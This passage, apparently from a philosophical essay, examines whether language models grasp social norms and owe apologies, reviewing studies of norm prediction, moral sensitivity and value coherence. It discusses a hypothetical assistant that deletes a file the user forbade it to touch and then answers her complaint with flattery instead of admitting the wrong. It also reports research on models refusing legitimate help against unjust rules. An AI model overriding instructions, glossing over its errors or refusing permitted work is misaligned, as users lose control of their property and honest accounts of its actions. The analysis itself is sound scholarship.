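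The design of the video experiment does carry over. In the Receipts case, the user's complaint partly served the purpose of the video by showing the assistant what it had done, and the assistant still didn't acknowledge the wrong. But it may have recognised the deletion without seeing the exchange as an outsider would. An experimenter could give the same model the transcript, present it as another assistant's work, and ask what the reply should have been. If the model answers that the assistant should have admitted overriding the user, it has the standard and failed to apply it to itself, as Beer's patients did. If it approves of "Great observation," another look at its own conduct is unlikely to help.

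## Social-norm competence and what it consists of

If a model reads the Receipts conversation and answers that the assistant should have admitted its mistake, it knows at least one rule about how to treat people. To know the rule as a social norm, the model would also have to know when people expect one another to follow it and who may object when someone breaks it. Theories of social norms describe these expectations in some detail and suggest which abilities to test.

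### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an influential definition of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Roughly, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule, know which situations it covers, and meet three further conditions. Queuing in a bakery is an example.

1. Conditional preference: a customer prefers to wait her turn, provided that she has the two expectations below.
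2. Empirical expectations: she believes that enough of the other customers wait their turn.
3. Normative expectations: she believes that enough of them think she ought to wait, and they may be ready to object if she doesn't.

If the same woman goes to a crowded bar where nobody queues, she walks up to the counter like everyone else. Her values haven't changed, but she no longer expects others to queue. By contrast, someone who refuses to steal bread even while everyone around her loots has an unconditional preference, which Bicchieri treats as the mark of a moral rule. People who put up umbrellas in the rain share a habit, but they don't expect it of one another.

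On this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. If the lights go out in the bakery and each customer assumes the others have stopped queuing, they may all push forward, although each would have waited if the others had. An observer who only counted how many people queued would miss the norm. Conversely, an assistant that apologised in the same way whatever people expected of it would not be following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, even if it was polite.

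In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that the function of norms is to make us accountable to one another, rather than to help us cooperate or coordinate, as is commonly held. Once a bakery has a norm of queuing, the person behind me can demand an explanation if I push in, and I can't dismiss her demand as none of her business.

The purpose of norms affects how we should judge an assistant. If norms exist to secure cooperation, an assistant that nearly always complies has most of what we want from it, and a rare failure to answer a complaint properly is a small defect. But the same assistant lacks something central if norms exist to make us accountable, because they then require us to answer to others as well as comply. The two purposes may be compatible, since people might cooperate partly because they can call one another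 to account. Even then, good compliance would not show that an assistant could respond when called to account.

### Grasping reasons and acting on them

Theories of responsibility describe the abilities that someone needs before we can fairly hold her to a norm. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace names two, the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's conduct by them. A person keeps these general powers even when she fails to use them. A single "Great observation" therefore doesn't show that an assistant lacks either. We would need to know how it behaves across many similar cases.

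John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make a similar division in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) between receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to turn them into choices and actions. They require much more of receptivity, which has to form an understandable pattern. Someone who would treat a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to stay at home, but not a price of $2,000, isn't receptive in the right way. Reactivity requires only that the process behind a person's action would have responded to some sufficient reason to act differently in at least one possible situation.

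Alfred Mele objected that this makes reactivity too easy. He imagined a man with such severe agoraphobia that he would not leave his house for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if the house caught fire. The man reacts to one reason, yet it seems wrong to blame him for missing the wedding. A program could meet the standard even more easily. If typing the instruction about Receipts in capital letters would have stopped the deletion, the assistant counts as reactive. A useful test has to measure how often a system acts on the reasons it recognises, and which ones it ignores.

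The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose laboratory has run several of the experiments below, makes much the same distinction in his essay for the Cosmos Institute. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence is the disposition to act on them. A person can know what is right and have little inclination to do it, or do the right thing without being able to explain why, as Huck does.

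Social norms complicate the analytical part, because the reasons they give depend on the situation, who is present and what has already happened. Combining these accounts with the definitions of a norm gives a list of abilities.

1. Noticing that a norm applies. During a job about disk space, the assistant has to register that the user's instruction decides what it may delete, and later that her message is a complaint.
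2. Choosing among norms that conflict. If the only large files were in Receipts, the assistant could not both free the space and leave the folder alone.
3. Seeing who is affected and who may complain. The user may complain, and perhaps her accountant may too, but a stranger who read the conversation would have less standing to do so.
4. Judging what a breach calls for. Restoring the file may be enough, or the assistant may owe an explanation or an apology as well.
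5. Acting on these judgements.

One process might supply several of these abilities, so the list doesn't say how many parts a competent system needs.

Testing any of them is difficult because good answers alone are weak evidence of competence. Julia Haas and colleagues discuss this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), where they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They add that many considerations can bear on one case, and that reasonable people disagree about the answers. Experimenters learn more by changing a case and checking whether the answer changes when it should and only then.

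### Predicting what people find appropriate

Models perform best at predicting which behaviour people approve of. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average ratings, and compared each model's typical error with how far each participant's ratings were from the average.

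| Model | Average error in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knew exactly what other Americans thought but personally saw nothing wrong with belching on a bus would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared norm to be, which is probably true of many ratings, though not all. The researchers also suggest giving people the same prediction task in future. Even without the comparison, an average error of less than one point on a ten-point scale shows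 that models have learned a great deal about American norms from text.

People rated the appropriateness of mumbling at the movies at 4 on average, perhaps because they thought of someone whispering to a friend so as not to disturb anyone. All four models rated it between about 1 and 2. Most of the models also rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants pictured a congregation reading hymns or prayers, while the models responded as if someone were reading a book. The models tended to err in the same direction, so a second model checking the first would often miss the error.

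The prompt named both the behaviour and the situation, so these tests don't measure whether a model notices a norm for itself, as the assistant in the Receipts case had to.

### Noticing what matters among distractions

Lazar's laboratory came closer to testing this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). Kilov, Guyot and colleagues assembled 1,000 short moral cases set among family and friends, at work, in public institutions and between social groups. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then asked again after adding material that should not affect the answer: a short emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated conversation before the question.

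Judging whether a list of features is right would take either many human experts or another model, and using another model assumes the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues instead measured only how similar a model's lists for the same case were with and without distractions. A fixed program converted each feature into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and scored the lists' similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about. A much smaller model scored at or below 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

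A model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would look perfectly stable, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging may also hide the kind of failure that matters most here. Suppose a model lists ten features of the Receipts case without distractions, and with distractions it omits only the fact that made the deletion wrong, which is that the user had forbidden it. If nine features match at 0.86 and the lost one matches its nearest neighbour at 0.61, the average is still 0.835, and the model would pass.

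What counts as a distraction is also open to dispute. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which cautions that moral irrelevance is highly subjective and depends on context. This is especially true of social norms. If the user mentions that her father has just died, her loss has no bearing on whether the assistant should have deleted the file, but it should affect how the assistant speaks to her about the deletion.

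Asking a model to list morally relevant features reveals that there are some. Lazar concedes in the Cosmos Institute essay that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of what moral sensitivity requires. He proposes a better test, which is whether a model can find the morally relevant event in a record of a real AI agent at work. His group has also annotated 190 first-person video clips, which contain far more irrelevant detail than a written story, but it has no human scores to compare with the models' scores. For now, the evidence that models can spot moral features when asked is much stronger than the evidence that they notice them unprompted.

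### Who may complain, and what should follow

Psychologists use stories about social blunders, or faux pas, to test whether people notice unintended offence. In one story, a woman has just put up new curtains when a friend visits, calls them horrible and hopes that she will replace them. Test-takers have to recognise that the remark was hurtful and that the friend didn't know the curtains were new. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave these stories to people and to language models. GPT-4 did worse than people, and Llama 2 did better.

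Further tests reversed this conclusion. GPT-4 had usually recognised the offensive remark, but would not say whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, because it wasn't stated in the story. When Strachan and colleagues asked which was more likely, GPT-4 answered correctly. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, even in stories that implied she did. Both models are now old, so their scores are little evidence about current ones, but the tests still show that a model can fail because it is cautious or pass because it has a bias that happens to suit the questions.

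*Beyond Right and Wrong*, a study of metanorms, tested newer models. In the study, 871 Americans answered questions about how the offender and various observers would feel in 450 everyday norm breaches, what each observer would do and what each should do. The observers included people close to the offender, acquaintances, colleagues and strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

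People's answers depended heavily on the relationship. Confronting the offender made up 35% of the expected responses from family and close friends but only 8% of those from strangers. Doing nothing made up 22% for family and close friends and 60% for strangers. People also expected more anger, disgust and contempt from strangers than from friends, so indifference does not explain the strangers' restraint. The researchers attribute it to a lack of standing. In their account, a stranger may disapprove strongly and still think it is not her place to speak, because interfering would itself break a norm.

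Besides predicting too much punishment, the models mispredicted how people use particular responses. People thought that acquaintances would gossip about an offender but should not, while some of the open models greatly overestimated how much gossip there would be. When the question was what observers should do, the models tended to replace gossip with direct confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. The researchers conclude that models lack the idea that enforcement depends on what others expect and on one's relationship to the offender. This conclusion is too strong, because several models, including all three commercial ones, predicted more inaction from strangers. The models seem to have learned the pattern incompletely.

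The commercial models were fairly good at predicting how the offender would feel. Guilt made up about 22% of the emotions that people attributed to offenders, and between 19% and 27% of those the models attributed. A model can therefore predict that someone in the assistant's position would normally feel guilty, and still reply as though nothing had happened. The study doesn't show whether models can also identify what the offender should do next, because the response options covered only what observers might do, such as gossiping, informing an authority or staying away. They left out apology, explanation and compensation, and none of the observers was the person the offender had wronged.

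### Rules that don't deserve obedience

Norms sometimes conflict, and some rules give us no good reason to follow them. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar tested whether models can tell these rules from good ones. They created 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule imposed by an authority such as a government, employer, landlord or family. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the rest, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception.

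The 18 model configurations refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests that involved a bad rule or a justified exception. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so they made some distinction between the two groups. The danger of the requested information explains part of the caution but not most of it, since the models still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that needed no dangerous knowledge. Willingness to help is also a poor measure of judgement. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests against bad rules, the highest share of any model, but it also helped users evade a fair rule in 33.5% of the control cases.

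One defense of the models is that they had only the user's side. Pattison and colleagues kept cases in which a reasonable reader would agree from the user's account that the rule was unjust, but an assistant cannot check that account, and people who want to break a rule often describe it unfairly. This is a good reason to ask questions or suggest a formal complaint. The researchers counted such suggestions as failures to help because they left the user unable to do what she had asked. Some of the responses included in the 75.4% may therefore have been sensible.

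In 56.5% of the refusals, according to the model that graded the responses, the assistant had considered whether the rule deserved to be followed and then refused anyway. If that is right, many refusals came from models that could assess the rule but didn't act on their assessment. But two human reviewers found that the grader gave models credit for this too readily, so the true share is probably lower.

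Extra reasoning didn't make GPT-5.4 more likely to help against bad rules, which is where reasoning was most needed. The model helped in 9.7% of cases when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it did not. Lazar blames training, arguing that developers taught models to enforce everyone else's rules while teaching them to obey their own.

### Whether judgements fit together

Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern suggests another kind of test, in which the experimenter strengthens a reason and checks whether the response changes accordingly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements each. Each ladder varied one property that makes an outcome better or worse. For instance, a ladder about wildlife might run from saving a few animals to saving a whole species.

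Ajayi and colleagues made models choose between each of seven progressively better statements and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers saving fifty animals to building a library, it should not switch to the library when the number rises to a hundred. The share of times a model chooses a statement over any one alternative should therefore never fall as the statements improve. The researchers measured how often this held across the whole sequence of seven.

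| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two statements from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so their failures did not come from misunderstanding the ladders. Knowing which statement was better did not consistently guide their choices when they were offered something else. Model size did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini.

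The standard is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. But a model that always chose the library, however many animals were at stake, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices changed unusually little from the bottom of a ladder to the top. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore be insensitivity, although a flat response is reasonable when the alternative is plainly much better or worse.

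These results are directly relevant to self-monitoring, because written reasoning gives a model a chance to check itself. Five of the six models in the table became more coherent with reasoning, and the weakest improved most. But the gains varied greatly by topic. GPT-5.4 went from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an order already present in the model's judgements but doesn't create one where it is missing.

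Coherence does not guarantee being right, since a consistently cruel agent like JoJo could score well on it. For social norms, coherence would also have to allow for expectations that differ between settings, since a person who queues in the bakery but not at the bar is not inconsistent.

### Learning from other people's reactions

If better monitoring won't supply these abilities, developers could try other ways to build them in. One approach starts from how people learn what is appropriate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes that the human brain contains something like a language model and that people act by completing patterns.

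1. A person takes in the situation, including who else is there and what role she has in it.
2. She completes the pattern, in effect by answering the question "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"
3. Other people react. Leibo and colleagues count every reaction that influences behaviour as a sanction, from imprisonment to a smile or a frown.
4. The reaction becomes part of the situation she responds to next. With repeated experience, the pattern settles into long-term memory.

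The theory separates explicit norms, which people can put into words and keep in mind, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. Implicit norms are stored in long-term memory and guide most behaviour without deliberation, which is why distraction rarely disrupts them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier and longer version, likewise traces norms to conventional patterns of sanctioning. On this view, people don't need to weigh the pros and cons of queuing, and ordinary good conduct depends little on monitoring one's own reasoning.

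The distinction suggests an explanation for the Receipts case. The instruction about the folder was an explicit norm that the assistant had only in its context window. A habit of checking for protected folders before every deletion could be in the model's weights, where it would be harder to lose. The assistant needs both the habit and the instruction, because training could not teach it which folder this user wanted to protect.

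A user's complaint is a sanction, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't settle into long-term memory as it would in a person. Developers can train the next version on people's reactions, but those often come from paid raters whom the model's mistakes haven't harmed. If the raters like friendly replies, the model may learn that an assistant like itself answers complaints with compliments. Pattern completion would then explain both this failure and the model's competence.

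Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than the usual economic ones because the theorist does not have to specify preferences or rewards in advance. That is a real advantage, but the theory replaces them with a brain-sized language model, which is not obviously simple. They also begin with adults who already know their culture and leave open how people learn it. As an account of what assistants still need to learn, the theory is therefore most useful on the role of sanctions.

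### Learning whose rules count

Someone who joins a new group has to find out which rules are in force, and may get conflicting advice. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, built a component that helps an AI agent do this. Their definition of normative competence is more social than Lazar's. It includes recognising a group's norms and the institutions behind them, changing one's behaviour in response to sanctions, and being able and willing to sanction others.

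They begin with a standard problem of cooperation. Suppose that several agents share an orchard, and each gets 3 units of fruit if all of them pick sparingly. One who strips the trees while the others hold back gets 5, so each is tempted to do it. Sanctions change the payoffs. If u is what an agent gains from the harvest and v is what the others' sanctions cost it, its final payoff is

u′ = u − v.

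If stripping the trees brings a sanction that costs 3, it is worth only 5 − 3 = 2, and picking sparingly becomes the better choice. (The figures are only illustrative.)

This works only if the agents agree on what to punish. Sarkar and colleagues assign that decision to a "classification institution", such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, which declares which acts are punishable. Once everyone else follows its list, no agent gains by punishing according to a different one. But a newcomer may find several would-be authorities, or one that everybody ignores. The normative module infers from the other agents' behavior which institution they follow, then takes the likely sanctions into account when choosing actions.

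Sarkar and colleagues tested the module in a simulated orchard, where the other agents followed fixed programs. An agent with the module identified the real authority faster than one without it, fitted in better with the group, and was better at ignoring an institution that the others ignored. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers, has since set out a wider programme with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), which covers normative competence and the institutions it depends on.

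An assistant faces a similar problem when its developer, the company that deploys it and the user all give it instructions. A module of this kind might learn that the user makes the final decision about her own folders. This ability is separate from self-monitoring because the assistant would have to acquire it by watching other people.

However, the module learns which authority a group obeys, not whether the group should obey it. In JoJo's country, it would correctly identify the dictator as the authority. The module could make blind refusal worse, since many of the bad rules in those tests came from authorities that people do obey. The agent also complies to avoid sanctions, so it would have no reason to respect the folder if the user never complained. In the formal model, a sanction only subtracts from the offender's payoff, so the agent can learn to avoid further sanctions but has no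 way to explain itself or make amends.

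## When an apology is owed

Even if a user gets her file back and the assistant never touches the folder again, she may still feel that it owes her something. Philosophers, linguists and sociologists have tried to explain what an apology adds to repair and better conduct. They disagree about the role of feelings and promises, but their accounts suggest a few things a speaker must recognise to apologise for the right reasons.

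### Apologies and similar replies

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* defines an apology as a declaration of regret, remorse or sorrow for having wronged, harmed, insulted or let down someone else. It reports growing agreement that a genuine apology acknowledges that the act happened and was inappropriate, accepts responsibility for it, expresses regret, and declares an intention not to do such things again.

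Several other replies to a complaint are easy to confuse with apologies. J. L. Austin separated two of them in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). When we justify an act, we accept that we did it but deny that it was bad. When we excuse it, we admit that it was bad but deny that we were fully responsible. In the Receipts case, the assistant could have replied in any of the following ways.

| Reply | Example | Admits the act | Admits it was wrong | Accepts blame |
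|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "The file is back in Receipts." | not clearly | no | no |
| Justification | "The disk was failing, and deleting that file saved the rest." | yes | no | no |
| Excuse | "Your instruction had dropped out of my context." | yes | yes | not fully |
| Sympathy | "I'm sorry you lost a receipt." | no | no | no |
| Polite formula | "Sorry, which folder did you mean?" | no | no | no |
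| Apology | "You told me to leave that file alone and I deleted it. That was wrong, and I'm sorry." | yes | yes | yes |

Three of these replies contain the word "sorry", but only one accepts blame. In *Just Apologies*, the philosopher Nick Smith (2013) criticizes some researchers for counting every "sorry" as an apology, including condolences on a grandmother's death and "I'm sorry you feel that way". The second example can make things worse. In *Apt Apologies*, Marks points out that a similar formula, "I am sorry you were put off by my remark", subtly blames the hurt person for being so sensitive.

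"I take responsibility" can mean accepting blame or only agreeing to fix the problem. A maintenance worker, for example, takes responsibility for cleaning up a mess that someone else made. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts* (2017), written for officials who decide whether remorse should reduce a punishment, Smith recommends the phrase "accepting blame" instead. An assistant that takes "full responsibility" for a missing file could likewise mean only that it will look for the file.

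### Regret, the rule and the person wronged

John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) describes what philosophers call felicity conditions, the conditions under which an utterance succeeds as a promise, a request or some other act. His conditions for thanking also apply to apologising, with small changes.

1. Content: the utterance concerns something the speaker did in the past.
2. Preparatory condition: the act was bad for the hearer, and the speaker believes that it was.
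3. Sincerity condition: the speaker regrets the act.
4. Essential condition: the utterance counts as an expression of that regret.

Searle holds that an apology that fails only the sincerity condition is still an apology, just as a promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep is still a promise. He later added that someone who apologises takes the content of the apology for granted. If I apologise for stepping on your toe, I'm not informing you that I stepped on it.

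These conditions don't mention a rule, so they apply to too many cases. Suppose two friends apply for the same job and one gets it. She may regret taking it from her friend, and losing it was certainly bad for him, but she did nothing wrong and doesn't owe him an apology.

In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman thought that people who apologise split themselves into a part that is guilty of the offence and a part that sides with the broken rule. In a full apology, the offender shows embarrassment, acknowledges what people expected of her and that their criticism is fair, rejects what she did, promises to behave properly, and offers some penance or compensation. An assistant that replies "Great observation" when a user points out its mistake sides with the user without admitting that it was at fault.

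Goffman was describing a performance, and a manipulative person can perform it well. Smith's standard is much stricter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "categorical apology" has twelve conditions. The offender:

1. helps to establish an agreed record of what happened
2. accepts blame
3. has the standing to apologise, because she caused the offence herself
4. identifies each harm separately
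5. identifies the moral principle behind each harm
6. endorses those principles
7. treats the victim as someone she must answer to in moral terms
8. regrets the act as a moral failure, and not only for its consequences
9. delivers the apology
10. reforms and makes redress
11. has sincere intentions
12. shows some emotion, such as guilt or sorrow

Few everyday apologies satisfy all twelve conditions. According to the encyclopedia, an apology that fails any of them falls short of a proper one, but Smith himself rejects the question of whether something "is or is not" an apology and looks at how much meaning it carries.

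Two of Smith's conditions are important here. An offender who runs several harms together may apologise for what Smith calls the "wrong wrong". If the assistant says only "I apologise for the missing file", it leaves out that it overrode the user's decision about her own papers, which was arguably the more serious wrong. An offender may also regret the wrong thing. In an American case, *People v. McDade*, the defendant told the court that he regretted "getting in the situation that I got in". The appeal court took him to be sorry for what he had done to himself, not to the victim. Smith warns that inarticulate defendants often talk this way without meaning anything so selfish, so a reviewer should ask what they meant before concluding that they did.

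### Why repair is not enough

In *More than Words*, Helmreich (2013) asks why an apology matters when the victim already knows everything it could tell her. He imagines that Jack has revealed a scandalous secret that Jill told him in confidence. When she questions him, he admits that he told it intentionally and that it was wrong. He also says that he regrets it because it was wrong and that he won't do it again. Jill now has all the information a good apology would contain, but Jack has not apologised. Helmreich concludes that apologising must do something besides inform.

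1. Someone who wrongs another person and then carries on as before treats her as someone it is acceptable to wrong in that way. He may not believe that it is acceptable. A friend who is always half an hour late may sincerely think that your time matters more than his, but he still treats it as if it mattered less.
2. Repair does not clearly end this treatment. If I recklessly break your coffee maker and silently hand you an envelope of money, I may be sorry, or I may think that I can break your things as long as I pay for them.
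3. To end it, the offender has to treat the victim as someone he owed it to not to act as he did. Nothing he offers now can fully make up for that, so she may accept or refuse it.
4. An apology begins to treat her in this way and commits the offender to continue. Helmreich calls this taking a stance.

The restored receipt is ambiguous in the same way as the envelope of money. It is compatible with regret, but also with the view that assistants may delete protected files if they put them back. A person can sometimes remove the ambiguity without words, for example by blushing or by spending a whole day finding the same model of coffee maker. Helmreich allows that an apology need not contain the word "sorry". An assistant has fewer ways to show what it means by a repair, so more depends on what it writes.

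On Helmreich's account, the reply also matters even if the deletion was an accident. He says that the mistreatment in an unintentional wrong starts afterwards, when the offender does nothing to redress it. On this view, the assistant may have begun mistreating the user only when it answered her complaint with a compliment.

Smith's list includes emotion, whereas Helmreich thinks that a sincere apology depends on commitment. Suppose I wait outside someone's office to apologise to him. As he comes out, I'm still convinced that I wronged him, but I feel no pang of regret. It would be odd if that meant I couldn't apologise sincerely. Strong feelings usually accompany the commitment in people, but Helmreich argues that countries and companies can apologise sincerely without having any. This view is more useful for evaluating language models, because an experimenter can check whether a model's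 later conduct fits the commitment without first settling whether the model feels anything. It leaves open whether a model has the standing to make such a commitment to anyone.

### What the speaker has to recognise

Together, these accounts suggest that a speaker who apologises for the right reasons recognises four things: that someone breached a norm, that she was the one who did it, that the breach wronged another person, and that she has no full excuse. Goffman's account supplies the norm, Searle's and Smith's make the act the speaker's own, and Helmreich's explains why it matters that there was a victim. Someone can be wronged without suffering a lasting loss. The user has all her documents back, but the assistant still overrode her.

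The condition about excuses needs a qualification, because we often expect people to apologise for harm that was not their fault. Helmreich gives the example of a driver who hits a car that suddenly swerved into his path. Even if nobody blames him, driving off without a word would be callous, and Helmreich quotes Adam Smith's remark that people regard such silence as "the highest brutality". Marks goes further and says that someone may be blameworthy for not apologising for a blameless act. He recalls telling a chemistry teacher that his test tube had broken on the floor, and the teacher correcting him by saying that he had broken it.

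The driver should acknowledge that he caused the damage. Sympathy alone is too little, since a bystander could offer that, but he doesn't have to accept blame. Similarly, a speaker with a full excuse should still acknowledge her part in the harm, and only a speaker without one owes an apology that accepts blame. Most real cases involve a partial excuse, such as that of an assistant that lost track of the instruction about Receipts but could have kept a note of it.

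### Five complaints in the same words

Suppose that the user says "That is wrong" on five different occasions while the assistant is tidying her computer.

1. A new fact: she asked which backup drive had room for 300 gigabytes of video, and the assistant named one with 400 gigabytes free, according to the list she had given it. She now mentions that she has since filled that drive with photos.
2. A harmless slip: the assistant reports that it removed 41 duplicate photos, but it removed 42.
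3. The deleted file: the assistant deleted a receipt from the folder she had told it not to touch.
4. A false accusation: she says that the assistant deleted an invoice. The log shows that she moved the invoice herself.
5. Harm caused by someone else: the assistant reports that a folder of old letters is empty. The folder should be full, but her brother wiped it last week.

| Complaint | Was there a breach? | By the assistant? | At her expense? | Full excuse? | What it calls for |
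|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | no | – | – | – | a new answer, perhaps with thanks |
| Harmless slip | yes, of accuracy | yes | hardly | no | the right number |
| Deleted file | yes | yes | yes | no | an apology as well as the file |
| False accusation | no | – | – | – | a polite denial, with the evidence |
| Someone else's harm | yes | no | yes | – | sympathy and help with recovery |

"Great observation" is a good reply to the new fact because the assistant's first answer was right given what she had told it, and she has helped it give a better one. The same reply is wrong in the case of the deleted file because it treats a breach as a new fact.

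If a user complains that the assistant gave her the wrong number of photos, it could reply "Sorry, 42", with "sorry" as a courtesy. A paragraph of remorse would be strange and might make her wonder what else had gone wrong. But if she had already copied the wrong number into an insurance claim, the same mistake would have caused her trouble, and she might deserve an apology. An assistant deciding whether to apologise therefore has to consider how the error affected the user, as well as the error itself.

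For the deleted file, a good reply might be: "I deleted a receipt after you told me not to touch that folder. I should have checked the path first, and I'm sorry. I've restored the file, and I'll check every path for the rest of this session." Here the assistant says what happened, accepts blame for the actual mistake, and makes a promise it has some chance of keeping.

The promise must be modest, because her complaint will not carry over to the next conversation unless the product stores it. Marks describes a similar difficulty with a man he once lived with, who kept accidentally stepping on his foot. The man's apologies seemed empty to Marks, even if they were sincere, because he was so unlikely to change. Marks concludes that it may sometimes be inappropriate to apologise for a fault that one has honestly tried and failed to correct. This seems too strong, because the man could have said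 that he was sorry for the pain and that it would probably happen again, which is more honest than a promise and better than silence. Helmreich also points out that people can sincerely apologise to a dying friend, even though they have no future conduct to promise. The assistant can therefore apologise for the deletion and warn the user to repeat her instruction next time.

The false accusation is difficult in a different way, because an apology would probably please her. But if Searle is right that apologising for something takes for granted that it happened, "I'm sorry I deleted your invoice" concedes that the assistant deleted it. Smith describes a similar problem in criminal courts, where innocent people who refuse to apologise can look remorseless and receive harsher punishments. He recommends that people accept exactly the share of blame they deserve. If the assistant had renamed the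 invoice, which made it hard to find, it should apologise for renaming it and deny having deleted it.

The assistant can appropriately say "I'm sorry about the letters" to express sympathy, but "I'm sorry, I should have been more careful" would be false. The right response would be less obvious if an earlier session of the same model had wiped the folder, because it isn't clear whether the present assistant would be apologising for its own action.

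### Fleig-Goldstein's objection to himself

Fleig-Goldstein considers apology as an objection to his claim that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment to a norm. The objection has a simple structure.

1. An agent with commitments must be prepared to own up to its failures.
2. Meta-reflection does not guarantee that it will be.
3. So meta-reflection is not sufficient for commitment.

He supports the second premise with the behaviour of language models. They sometimes apologise and can often correct their mistakes, but he says they can't reliably tell when an apology is warranted and when a new point has overturned an earlier view in the normal course of a discussion. They often treat "You're right", "That's a great new point" and "I apologize for my earlier error" as interchangeable, and choose among them to keep the conversation smooth. He grants that "it is not clear that more meta-reflection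 alone will suffice" to correct this.

He first replies that sincerity depends on a broader web of commitments, such as a commitment to honesty rather than manipulative appeasement, and that actions show commitment better than words do. He then claims that meta-reflection is "exactly the capacity needed to distinguish conversational development from apology-warranting failures". He describes it here as the capacity to recognise an error as an error relative to the task, the earlier exchange and the agent's stated aims, and to regulate one's response accordingly. He concludes that only an agent with this capacity can be selective enough to participate meaningfully in practices of accountability.

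The phrases "the capacity needed" and "only with that capacity" express a necessary condition, but the objection was about sufficiency. A driver needs good eyesight to read road signs, but she also has to learn what they mean. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his earlier concession. If meta-reflection were enough to tell these situations apart, there would be little reason to doubt that more of it would help models do so.

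The reply is a fairly good argument for necessity. An assistant that gives way whenever a user insists will apologise for deleting the invoice even though it never did, just as GPT-3 would agree that 3 + 3 = 7. To apologise only for what it did, a system has to keep track of its actions even when someone misleads it, and meta-reflection includes the ability to resist that kind of pressure. The argument is less convincing about the ability to improve. The man who kept stepping on Marks's foot could tell exactly when he had hurt someone, but he never found a way to stop. Fleig-Goldstein could say that the man was doing his best within his limits, but would then need to specify which limits count, as with the novice carer.

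The five complaints show the limits of his description of meta-reflection. The assistant could compare its conduct with the task, the earlier exchange and its stated aims, and work out that it made no mistake about the backup drive, the invoice or the letters. But by this test, the wrong number of photos and the deleted receipt are both errors. If the user had asked for an exact count, the miscount also breached an instruction, as the deletion did. The two errors differ mainly in how they affected the user, and his list omits her. He could easily add her interests and her authority over her files, but an assistant that could recognise when it had wronged her in these respects would already have much of the competence in dispute.

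### A dilemma about the goal

Fleig-Goldstein defines meta-reflection relative to a goal, which creates a further problem that he does not discuss. The goal may or may not include owning up.

Suppose first that the goal is the user's task. An experimenter gives the assistant one point for each gigabyte it frees and subtracts 50 for each protected file missing at the end. The assistant frees 20 gigabytes, deletes a receipt, restores it when the user complains, and checks every later path. It scores 20 points whether it apologises or tells her "Great observation".

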